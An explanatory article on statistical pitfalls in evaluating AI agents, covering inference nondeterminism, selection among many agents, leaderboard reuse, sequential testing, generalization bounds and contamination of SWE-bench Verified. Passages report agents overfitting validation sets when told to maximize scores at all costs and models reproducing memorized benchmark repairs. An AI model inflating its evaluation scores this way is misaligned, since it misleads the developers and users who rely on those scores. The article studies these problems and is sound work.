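Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

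The order in which a language model's server adds numbers depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. The batch size changes with the load on the server, so other people's requests can alter an agent's output even though the requests exchange no information. Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that language models' outputs vary because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, since a graphics processor gives exactly the same result when it repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times.

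A rounding difference matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable. An agent writes so many tokens that a near tie is likely somewhere, and once rounding changes one token, every later token is conditioned on different text. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this at higher temperatures, because a small change in the probabilities can change which token has the highest Gumbel total.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature 0 delayed these differences without preventing them. With the minimal harness, the median first difference moved from token 5 to token 56 for DeepSWE-preview and from token 9 to token 32 for Qwen3-32B. The run-to-run standard deviation of the overall score was between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points at temperature 0. It was higher than at the usual temperature in four of the six combinations of model and harness and lower in none, but ten runs per combination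 are too few to show that temperature 0 makes scores less stable.

Temperature 0 can also change the agent's ability. With the minimal harness, DeepSWE-preview's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2's barely changed, from 63.5% to 63.8%. A developer who deploys DeepSWE-preview at its usual temperature learns little about its expected score from a test at temperature 0.

Thinking Machines recommends software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. This can be slower, because the fastest order depends on the batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), an article from a company that sells code-editing models, reports 80 different outputs in 1,000 identical runs without such software and the same output every time with it, with an overhead of about 34%. Even with this software, the results can change with a different processor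 or software version.

### The cost of one seed per task

If the evaluator controls every source of randomness, one fixed seed per task makes the evaluation repeatable. This helps a developer find out why an episode failed, or check that a change to the harness has not altered the agent's behaviour, but fixing the seeds also hides the run-to-run error.

Qwen3-32B's ten runs with R2E-Gym averaged 23.9%, and the best scored 26.4%. If an evaluator had fixed the seeds of the best run, every repetition would have given 26.4%. The score would appear to have no run-to-run error, although it was 2.5 points above the average. Users will run the agent with different seeds, so they need the average over seeds. Repeating the test with the same seeds provides no further information about that average.

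Using several fixed seeds per task keeps the evaluation repeatable and lets the evaluator estimate run-to-run error from the differences between seeds. She should draw the seeds before testing and report the results for all of them, because choosing seeds after seeing the scores would bias the average.

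## What changes when results on the set guide later choices?

Most of the bounds so far require the developer to finalize the agent before the test. In practice, developers test many versions, keep the best, and use its failures to decide what to build next. The episode set then influences which agent they report, and the reported score tends to be too high.

### The best of 100 equal agents

Suppose a developer tests 100 agents on 100 episodes each, and every agent passes each episode with probability 50%. Each agent's score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the agents' results are independent, the best of them scores about 62% on average and the worst about 38%.

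For 62 passes in 100 episodes, the Clopper–Pearson interval is 52% to 72%, which excludes the true rate of 50%. In 83% of such contests, the winner passes at least 61 episodes, which puts its whole interval above 50%. An agent chosen in advance has a less than 2% chance of passing that many. The wider Hoeffding interval excludes the winner's true rate in 28% of contests.

Each interval is valid for its own agent, but a few of the 100 will miss the true rate, and picking the highest score means picking from the ones that miss on the high side. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the same bias across a whole leaderboard. Among models with equal mean performance, scores near the top tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low. The bias is smaller if the agents' true rates differ. An agent with a true rate of 80% would nearly always beat 99 agents at 50%, so its score would be almost unbiased.

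### The union bound

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. For one agent, the score misses the true rate by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). For k agents fixed in advance, the probability that any score misses by that much is therefore at most 2k·e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

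ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

The bound holds for all k agents at once, so it also holds for whichever one the developer picks. With 100 episodes and δ = 0.05, the half-width is 13.6 points for one agent and 20.4 points for 100 agents. With 100 agents, the winner's interval runs from 42% to 82%, which includes the true rate of 50%. The winner's Clopper–Pearson interval, with a failure probability of δ/100 per agent, runs from 44% to 78%.

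The number of agents appears only inside a logarithm, so even a million agents would raise the half-width to just 29.6 points. With 100 agents, the developer needs 225 episodes to bring it back to 13.6 points. She has to count every agent she tested, including those she discarded, so a reader who sees only the winner's score cannot make the correction.

She could also choose the winner on one set of tasks and report its score on another. With 200 tasks, the union bound gives ±14.4 points for all 100 agents. Using half of the tasks to choose and the other half to report gives ±13.6 points for the winner alone. The widths are similar, but choosing on only 100 tasks is less reliable. In return, splitting lets her use the first half in any way she likes.

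### When each agent depends on earlier scores

The union bound becomes much weaker if the developer builds each agent after seeing the previous scores. A score on 100 pass/fail episodes has 101 possible values, and each could lead her to build a different second agent. The third agent depends on two scores, so it could be any of 10,201. The bound for three tests must therefore cover as many as 10,303 possible agents, although she builds only three.

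Her working habits determine in advance what she would build after each sequence of scores, so the union bound still holds if k counts every agent she might have built. After ten tests there are about 10¹⁸ such agents, so the half-width is 47.6 points.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this risk with an attack on a contest with yes/no questions. A participant submits many random lists of answers, keeps those that score at least half, and then submits the majority answer to each question among the kept lists. Those lists agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines their small advantages into a higher score.

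With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random lists, the final list scores about 61% by a rough calculation, but it would get 50% on new questions. If the participant had fixed all 1,000 lists in advance, the union bound would have limited the error to 3.6 points. The final list's error of about 11 points exceeds that limit because she built the list from the scores. Few developers would do this on purpose, but repeatedly keeping the changes that raised the score works in a similar way.

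### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish less. For scores where higher is better, their mechanism works as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses a step size η, for example 5 percentage points.
2. She calculates each new agent's score privately.
3. If it exceeds the best published score by more than η, she publishes it, rounded to a multiple of η.
4. Otherwise she publishes the old best score again.

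With a step of 5 points, the best score can improve only about 20 times, however many agents the developer submits. Between improvements, she learns only that the latest agent was not clearly better. Blum and Hardt show that t submissions can produce at most (4t/η)^(1/η + 2) different histories, and apply the union bound to these. With plain scores, the number of histories grows exponentially with t.

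"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" describes a leaderboard whose published best score is guaranteed to be close to the true success rate of the best agent so far, with an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n episodes. The guarantee does not cover the other agents' scores. By the paper's formula, keeping the error within 10 points after 1,000 submissions takes about 43,000 episodes at 95% confidence. If the leaderboard published plain scores instead, the union bound would require about 670,000.

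The Ladder also assumes that each participant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the required number of episodes grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

Agent evaluations with 100 episodes are far too small for this guarantee. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) comes closer with a stricter version, in which the evaluator tells the developer only whether each submission beat the previous best. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, about 14 million sequences of answers can lead to the seventh improvement. With 5,000 test examples, the half-width is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. With 100 episodes, the same formula gives 17 and 33 points. These are wide, but narrower than the 47.6 points after only ten submissions when the evaluator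 reports full scores.

### The reusable holdout

The reusable holdout, introduced by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, lets the developer check every agent's score. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, uses two sets of episodes:

1. The developer can study the training set freely, while the evaluator keeps the holdout set hidden.
2. For each agent, the evaluator compares the average scores on the two sets.
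3. If they differ by less than a threshold, to which she adds random noise, she returns the training score.
4. Otherwise she returns the holdout score with noise added and subtracts one from a budget B.
5. When the budget reaches zero, she stops answering.

When the agent does about equally well on both sets, the developer learns only that the training score was roughly right. Because of the noise, changing a single holdout episode would hardly change the probability of any answer. This property, called differential privacy, prevents the developer from learning enough about individual holdout episodes to fit an agent to them.

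With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the agent's expected score, provided fewer than B agents have training scores that are off by more than half the tolerance. The number of agents can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, and B can grow almost as fast as the square of that size.

The proof's constants make this guarantee useless for agent evaluations. With 100 agents, a tolerance of 10 points, and B = 1, it requires about 1.4 million holdout episodes. Dwork and colleagues note that tighter constants are possible, but an evaluator with a few hundred tasks will do better by reserving some of them for a single final test.

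### Does reuse do much harm in practice?

Image classification researchers reused the same test sets for years, apparently without much overfitting. One piece of evidence is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which found that newer models lost less accuracy than older ones on a rebuilt ImageNet test set. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one. The same group had already found this pattern with CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small photographs, where accuracy fell by 4% to 10% (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018).

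Competitions provide a cleaner test, because the public and final rankings use data from the same source. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings in over 100 contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. According to Bertran and colleagues' summary, the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automatic searches for the best model settings and found no such overfitting in about 60% of runs and some in the rest.

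One explanation is that developers usually ask only whether a new model clearly beats the old one. Blum and Hardt point out that such developers are in effect following the Ladder. Competing models also tend to make the same mistakes, so 100 of them give far fewer than 100 independent chances of a lucky score.

Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful strategies are simple. They had agents based on Claude Opus develop machine-learning models for eight tasks, then gave a fresh agent only a short description of each improved model. With a 32-token description, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A description that short has little room for details of particular test examples. Agents that were told only whether each model was an improvement did at least as well on unseen data as agents that saw full scores.

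The result changed when the agents received the validation examples and were told to maximize the validation score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. None of these 38 gains remained when a fresh agent worked from a 128-token description.

This evidence is only moderately reassuring for agent evaluations because it comes from test sets with thousands of examples. If 100 models each have a true success rate of 50%, the best score will be about 1.3 points too high on average with 10,000 questions, and about 12 points too high with 100 episodes. Developers who read the transcripts of failed episodes also learn much more than they would from the score alone.

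### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Selective reporting can bias a leaderboard even if nobody fits a model to the test data. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous replies. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested several private variants on Chatbot Arena and could choose to publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4.

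Two identical copies of one model, submitted to show that luck alone can change a ranking, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The paper also reports a simulation of the gain from choosing the best variant, but its figures are inconsistent: about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that choosing a truly better variant is not a bias, because part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model.

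Luck can still matter, even though the objection to the simulation is sound. The two identical copies had error margins of about ±21 points. If these are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. LMArena's estimate of 11 points implies margins about half as wide. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many votes each variant received.

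LMArena also points out that the bias fades as users cast new votes. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 votes had come in after the release. A fixed episode set has no such correction, because running the winner again on the same tasks removes the effect of lucky runs, but the tasks still suit that agent unusually well.

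### Stopping when the result looks good

An evaluator can also bias a result by using the results so far to decide when to stop. Suppose an agent's true pass rate is 50%, and she computes a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval after every episode, stopping as soon as it excludes 50%. Six straight passes or six straight failures at the start are enough. She stops within 20 episodes in 11% of tests, whereas a single interval computed after 20 episodes would exclude 50% in only 4%. If she sets no limit on the number of episodes, she is certain to stop eventually and wrongly conclude that the pass rate isn't 50%.

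Each check gives the interval another chance to miss the true value. She can correct for this with the union bound by allowing a failure probability of δ/(t(t + 1)) at check number t. These probabilities sum to at most δ however many times she checks, so every interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, simultaneously across all checks. Such intervals are called anytime-valid because they remain valid whenever she stops. With Hoeffding's bound, the correction widens the half-width after 100 episodes from 13.6 to 25.4 points.

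Betting gives a more efficient test. To test the claim that the pass rate is at most 50%, the evaluator starts with $1. Her money grows by half after each pass and shrinks by half after each failure. If the claim is true, she cannot expect to gain on any bet, and her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. She can therefore reject the claim as soon as she reaches $20. If the agent's true pass rate is 80%, rejection takes about 17 episodes on average.

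Statisticians call this kind of capital an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026) applies e-processes to language models and rejects a claim once the capital reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted probability of a false rejection. The model must be fixed before the evaluator draws the test examples, so the method corrects for early stopping but not for choosing among models. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) and *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) address whole leaderboards.

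### How many episodes early stopping saves

Developers need such tests to check whether an update has made an agent worse. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates that running 50 scenarios 100 times each, at $5 to $15 per run, would cost $25,000 to $75,000. His framework uses the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

For example, a developer might want to know whether an agent still passes 90% of the time or has dropped to 80%. After each run, she divides the result's probability at an 80% pass rate by its probability at 90%, then adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to a running total. A pass lowers the total by 0.12 and a failure raises it by 0.69. She accepts the agent if the total falls to −2.25 and reports a regression if it rises to 2.89. These limits keep the false-alarm rate at about 5% and the rate of missed regressions at about 10%.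 Starting from zero, she can accept the agent after 20 straight passes or report a regression after five straight failures.

Bhardwaj reports that this test reduced the number of runs by 78%, which probably overstates the benefit. Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs for the test in this example, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. Bhardwaj's formula for a test of fixed size gives 190 runs, but it includes a factor of two meant for comparing two separately tested agents. A fixed-size test of one agent needs about 100 runs, so the saving is closer to half.

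Testing 50 scenarios also creates a multiple-comparisons problem. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, an unchanged agent fails at least one 92% of the time. Bhardwaj corrects for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, a refinement of the union bound.

Robotics researchers use sequential tests to compare two policies. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), the evaluator chooses a false-alarm rate and a maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, she uses a rule to decide whether to continue or stop. The rule is designed to minimize the average number of trials without exceeding the false-alarm rate. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to graded scores.

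An evaluator comparing AISI's two Mythos checkpoints, which completed the simulated attack in 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 attempts, would also need to choose a stopping rule in advance. If she kept adding attempts until Fisher's test gave p < 0.05, her false-alarm rate would exceed 5%. A sequential rule chosen beforehand would let her stop early without exceeding that rate. If she were running a list of different tasks, she would also need to put them in random order, because stopping early after the easy tasks would make the agent look better than it is.

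## What can be guaranteed for an agent trained on the same episodes?

A developer can use a fixed episode set to train an agent as well as to test finished ones. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the agent scores well on the set. The final score tends to be too high for the same reason that the best score among 100 agents does. However, training chooses among far more policies than anyone could test one by one.

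### Why training needs a uniform bound

The union bound depends on k, the number of agents the developer could have chosen. If a parameter can be any real number, k is infinite and the union bound gives no guarantee. Computers store parameters with limited precision, so k is finite in practice, but enormous. A model with 4 billion parameters of 16 bits each is one of 2^(64 billion) possible models, and the union bound would need about 2.2 trillion episodes for a half-width of 10 points. A useful guarantee must hold for every policy in a class at once and depend on something other than the number of policies.

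Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the agent learns from the scores of its own episodes, and each change to its policy changes the distribution of those episodes. The policy affects which files the agent opens and which errors it encounters, whereas a program that classifies photographs doesn't affect which photographs it is trained on. Wang and colleagues point out that developers usually generate episodes with the current policy, update it, and repeat, which makes it hard to separate training episodes from test episodes.

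Drawing the random numbers in advance, as in Ng and Jordan's scenarios, removes this difficulty. The distribution of scenarios does not depend on the policy, and each policy has a fixed score in each scenario, just as each classifier is right or wrong about each photograph. The theory of generalization for classifiers therefore applies to agents too.

### Low complexity and uniform convergence

Ng and Jordan prove such a result for agents with two actions. Their result depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the policy class. A class shatters a set of states if, for every way of assigning one of the two actions to each state, some policy in the class chooses exactly those actions. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

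Suppose a coding agent sees how many software tests still fail and can either submit its repair or keep editing. Each policy in the class has a threshold and submits when the number of failing tests is at or below it. The class shatters any single state, because the agent submits under a high enough threshold and keeps editing under a low enough one. It cannot shatter two states, because, for example, no threshold makes the agent submit with seven failing tests but keep editing with three. The VC dimension is therefore 1, however many thresholds there are.

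A class with VC dimension d can produce at most (eN/d)^d different patterns of actions on N states, if N is at least d. With two actions and H steps per episode, an agent can make choices in fewer than 2^H states in a given scenario. For n scenarios, N is therefore at most n·2^H, and the logarithm of the number of patterns is at most d(ln(en/d) + H·ln 2). This logarithm takes the place of ln k in the union bound. It grows at most linearly with H, even though the number of reachable states grows exponentially. The full proof compares two sets of scenarios because the patterns depend on which scenarios the evaluator drew.

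The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's score is within ε of its expected score if the number of scenarios is at least some polynomial in d, the episode length, the required precision and ln(1/δ). The policy with the best score then has an expected score within 2ε of the best expected score in the class. The required number of scenarios does not depend on the environment's complexity or number of states. The result extends to any finite number of actions. An evaluator cannot use it to calculate a half-width, because it doesn't specify the polynomial.

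### When simple policies are not enough

With infinitely many actions, a simple policy class no longer guarantees that scores are close to expected scores. In Ng and Jordan's example, each policy always takes the same action, and every action leads to a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability. Every policy therefore has an expected score of 0, yet for any finite set of scenarios, some policy gets a reward of 1 in all of them.

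The problem comes from how the simulator uses its random number p, which is uniform between 0 and 1. Each action has a losing set, made up of finitely many intervals with a total length of one half, and the agent loses if p falls in it. Every such set whose intervals have rational endpoints belongs to some action. Suppose there are three scenarios, with p equal to 0.12, 0.40 and 0.83. One action's losing set consists of the intervals from 0.15 to 0.35 and from 0.45 to 0.75. An agent that always takes this action wins all three scenarios but loses half the time on new random numbers. Adding more scenarios doesn't help, because there is always a losing set that avoids them all.

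A simulator could have this problem by accident. Suppose a simulated package server determines timeouts from the scenario's random number and a hash of the request's text. Changing one character of the text gives an unrelated hash, so each wording of the same request times out in a different third of the scenarios. With ten scenarios, a developer who adds different meaningless comments to the request needs about 58 attempts on average to find one that avoids every timeout. In new scenarios, the request would still time out a third of the time.

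In Ng and Jordan's example, the problem disappears if the simulator makes the agent lose whenever p is at most 0.5, regardless of its action. This simulator is simpler but describes the same environment. Their general solution therefore limits the complexity of the simulator and the policies together. Each policy, combined with the simulator, defines a function that gives the next state from the current state and the random number. The set of these functions must have a low pseudo-dimension, which extends the VC dimension to functions with numerical values. The functions must also be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. If the reward is Lipschitz continuous too, a polynomial number of scenarios is again enough.

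These conditions suit robots better than coding agents, because changing one character in a program can change everything that happens afterwards. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Ng and Jordan mention an alternative that does not require continuity, for policies with few parameters and simulators that use a limited number of arithmetic operations.

### A gridworld and a bicycle

Ng and Jordan tested their method, PEGASUS, on a five-by-five maze. The agent loses a point for every step until it reaches the opposite corner, and 20% of its moves go in a random direction. It sees only which neighbouring squares contain walls. With eight possible observations and four moves, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 policies. They tried all of them on the same scenarios and kept the best.

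Averaged over 10,000 repetitions, the search found good policies with surprisingly few scenarios and approached the best possible policy as the number of scenarios increased. The results were slightly worse when a hash function scrambled the random numbers differently for each state and action. Scrambling could not have a large effect because the policy class is finite, so the union bound applies. If scores range from 0 to 1, 739 scenarios are enough to put the average scores of all 65,536 policies within 0.1 of their expected scores with 95% confidence, however the simulator uses its random numbers.

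In the second experiment, a simulated bicycle had to reach a goal one kilometre away with a radius of 10 metres. The agent controlled the handlebars and the rider's balance, using 15 features of the bicycle's state and 30 adjustable weights. Training used only 30 scenarios. Ng and Jordan trained ten policies and tested each on 50 rides. Each policy's median distance to the goal was between 0.995 and 1.07 km, and the longest of the 500 rides was also about 1.07 km. Earlier researchers had reported about 7 km on the same simulator, and a best single trial of about 1.7 km.

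The policies worked well on later rides, despite the apparent risk of overfitting 30 weights to 30 scenarios. Those rides are the best evidence that the policies generalize, because the theorem gives no numerical bound for 30 scenarios. For a policy that completes 50 rides without failure, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure rate is 5.8%.

### Rademacher complexity and episode length

Wang and colleagues use a measure that depends on the scenarios as well as the policies. Suppose the evaluator tosses a coin for each of n scenarios and writes down σᵢ = 1 for heads and −1 for tails. She then looks for the policy whose scores best match the coin tosses. The Rademacher complexity is the average result over many draws of coins and scenarios:

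Rad = E[ max over policies of (1/n) Σ σᵢ · scoreᵢ ].

With a single policy, the average is zero, because its scores don't depend on the coin flips. If the class is so flexible that, whatever the flips, some policy scores 1 on every head and 0 on every tail, the average is 1/2. With high probability, the gap between observed and expected score is at most 2·Rad plus a term proportional to 1/√n, for every policy at once. The paper's lemma omits the factor of 2, and without it the bound fails for the flexible class above.

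To limit the Rademacher complexity, Wang and colleagues assume that the environment, the policy and the reward are all Lipschitz continuous. Let ν be the largest factor by which one step can multiply a small difference between two states, including the effect of the agent's reaction to it. The total reward is then Lipschitz continuous in the policy's parameters, with a constant β proportional to

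Σ γᵗ (νᵗ − 1)/(ν − 1), summed from t = 0 to T,

where T is the length of the episode and γ, at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The Rademacher complexity is at most of order β·√(number of parameters/n).

Long episodes make β very large if differences grow from step to step. With ν = 1.1 and γ = 1, the sum is about 75 for ten steps and 1.5 million for 100. With ν = 0.9, where differences shrink, it rises only from 41 to 910. Many agent tasks seem closer to the first case, since an early mistake can lead to a different course of action. The bound does not apply to text, because an agent's next token changes abruptly when another token becomes more probable.

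Wang and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation with 128 training and 128 test episodes. They made the policy smoother by raising the temperature of its last layer, so that its actions changed less when the state changed. As the temperature rose from 0.001 to 1,000, the gap between training and test reward fell from 0.554 to 0.471. They describe the opposite trend in the text, but their numbers are consistent with the theory that smoother policies have smaller gaps.

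The size of the effect fits the formula less well. The policy's measured Lipschitz constant fell by a factor of 67, while the gap fell by only 15%. In another test, the gap was about 0.2 for networks with 65,600 to 263,200 parameters and rose to 0.418 for one with 1.1 million. Larger networks generally had larger gaps, but the formula greatly overestimates them. For the smallest network, √(number of parameters/n) is about 23 even before multiplying by β.

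### Why large networks give vacuous bounds

A bound is vacuous if it rules out no possible score, for example if it shows only that an agent's success rate is at least −40%. Zhu and colleagues explain that VC and Rademacher bounds are often vacuous for modern language models because VC dimension and Rademacher complexity both increase with the number of parameters. A class of large networks includes policies that have memorized the answers to all the training tasks and fail on everything else. A uniform bound must hold for these policies too, so it cannot be tight, even if training normally produces a better policy.

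PAC-Bayes bounds (from "probably approximately correct") avoid this by giving different policies different bounds. Before seeing the training tasks, the developer chooses a prior, a distribution that assigns each policy a weight. After training, she chooses another distribution, the posterior, and the agent draws its policy from it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every posterior at once:

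expected score ≥ observed score − √((KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(posterior weight/prior weight) over policies drawn from the posterior. Suppose the prior gives 1,000 policies equal weight. If the posterior puts all its weight on one of them, KL is ln 1,000, or 6.9, much as in the union bound. If it spreads its weight evenly over 100 good policies, KL is only ln 10, or 2.3. The bound is valid even if the prior is poor, but it will be wide.

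Choosing a posterior involves a trade-off. As Wang and colleagues note, a posterior concentrated on the best-scoring parameters has a high observed score but also a large KL divergence, and adding noise to the parameters reduces both. The guarantee covers the average over the posterior, not any one policy that the developer draws from it and deploys.

The constants in the bound also matter. With 100 episodes, δ = 0.05 and KL = 0, the formula above subtracts 17 points from the observed score, while the version in Wang and colleagues' paper subtracts 82 points.

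### Guarantees for robots

PAC-Bayes bounds can be narrow if the policies are simple. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, trained robots to minimize the bound itself rather than the number of failures on the training set. In one simulation, a wheeled robot with a depth sensor had to drive around 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. It could choose among 50 steering rules with equal prior weight. The table gives the success rates guaranteed at 99% confidence and estimates of the true rates from 100,000 further environments.

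| Training environments | Guaranteed success rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

The guarantee from 100 environments is as good as one from an ordinary test. If the trained robot had failed in 9 of 100 fresh environments, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on its success rate would be 82.1% at the same confidence. Majumdar and colleagues got this guarantee without fresh environments because choosing among 50 rules limits overfitting. When they replaced the 50 rules with a continuous range described by ten parameters, the guarantee from 100 environments fell to 77.6%, although the true success rate was 92.5%.

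They also trained a neural network to grasp objects with a simulated robot arm. With 2,000 training objects, the guaranteed success rate was 70.6%. Most of the network had already been trained on photographs and stayed fixed, so the bound had to account only for the last three layers.

For a small drone, 1,000 simulated environments gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and the real drone avoided the obstacles in 18 of 20 trials. These trials are encouraging but cannot confirm the guarantee, because their 95% lower limit on the success rate is only about 72%, and the guarantee applies to simulated environments, not the netted area where the drone flew.

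### Compressing what a language model learned

Zhu and colleagues apply the same idea to Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. They train it by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. The prior gives more weight to models with short descriptions.

The proof is a union bound that allows model h a failure probability of δ·P(h), instead of an equal share of δ/k for each of k models. The prior weights P(h) add up to at most 1. If a computer file of C bits describes the model, its weight can be about 2^(−C), so ln(1/P(h)) is at most C·ln 2 + 2·ln C, where the second term accounts for encoding the file's length. A model with a description of C bits therefore gets about the same bound as one chosen from 2^C models, however many parameters it has.

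The file has to describe only what training changed, because the original Qwen model is the same for every possible outcome. Zhu and colleagues make this change very small in three steps:

1. They train a "teacher" by reinforcement learning, using an ordinary method with many adjustable parameters.
2. They train a "student" to imitate the teacher on answers that the student writes itself. The student differs from the original model by only 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 numbers in total.
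3. They round each of these numbers to one of five values and compress the list.

The teacher can be arbitrarily complex, since the bound depends only on the final student and its score. The students keep 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and each student's description takes up less than a kilobyte. The last column of the table shows how many points the formula subtracts from the observed accuracy at 95% confidence.

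| Training tasks | Number of tasks | Description (bits) | Points subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The resulting lower bounds are 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy, which shows that the students learned something that carries over to new tasks from the same source. The database tasks resemble agent work, since the model can send up to five rounds of queries before it answers. Compression was essential, because the bounds for the same model were vacuous with a standard method for training a small part of the network. When the student learned by reinforcement learning instead of imitating a teacher, its bound was 15% lower on average. Zhu and colleagues caution that nobody has yet shown that much larger models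 can be compressed this far without losing accuracy.

The method needs far more tasks than most agent benchmarks have. With 500 training tasks, the formula would subtract more than 100 points for even the shortest of these descriptions. For the formula to subtract only 20 points, the description could be at most about 41 bits long, roughly the size of a five-letter word.

The guarantee also requires the original model to be independent of the training tasks. If Qwen's developers had trained it on some of these tasks, the original model would contain information about them that the short description does not include. The general-knowledge set includes MMLU and other public collections much older than Qwen3.5, so this condition may well fail.

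Guaranteeing a finished model's performance takes far fewer tasks if the tasks are fresh. Zhu and colleagues prove that the bound no longer depends on the model's description length if the developer chooses the model independently of the test tasks. With 64 runs per task, 198 fresh mathematics tasks would give the same 10.9-point margin as the 456,285 training tasks. A bound from the training set is still useful for understanding why training works, or when the policies are as simple as the robot's steering rules. If the goal is only to measure how good a trained language model is, it is better to keep a few hundred tasks out of its training.

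### Benchmark tasks in the training data

Developers can train on a benchmark without intending to, because language models learn from huge collections of public text and code that may include benchmark tasks and their solutions. Researchers call this contamination. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its 500 tasks come from real bugs in 12 open-source projects, and anyone can read the fixes online.

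OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports two problems with the benchmark. OpenAI first examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that were not part of the task.

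This percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI chose tasks that o3 found difficult. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks. If an agent with no prior knowledge of the benchmark failed all 82 and passed the rest, it would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for improvement without such knowledge.

Contamination can help an agent pass even the flawed tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which would account for 6.2 points of its score. One task's tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the instructions did not clearly specify. This parameter and the software version that introduced it both appeared in the model's reasoning.

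OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task, with up to 15 attempts to draw out what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the instructions for some tasks. Gemini reproduced one task's instructions and repair, including line numbers, when given only the task's ID. Another model checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not show how many points each gained as a result. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "flawed".

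None of the bounds above can correct a contaminated score. Hoeffding's bound assumes that the agent does not depend on the tasks. A uniform bound would allow for such dependence, but it would have to cover everything the model learned in its original training, which takes billions of bits to describe. Running the benchmark more times doesn't help either, because the agent reuses the same memorized repairs in every run.

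The remedy is to test the agent on new tasks that the developer could not have used in training. If these tasks are drawn at random, the ordinary bounds apply again, however the developer trained the agent. Five hundred such tasks give a margin of error of ±6.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, for a model of any size. Tasks written after training has ended are the safest, because a search for memorized text can miss a task that appeared in the training data only in paraphrase.

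OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. OpenAI reports results on the public part of that benchmark, so later models may learn those tasks too. It also calls for benchmarks written privately by experts, like its own GDPVal, where trained reviewers grade the work. This is expensive, and the tasks remain fresh only while they stay out of training data.

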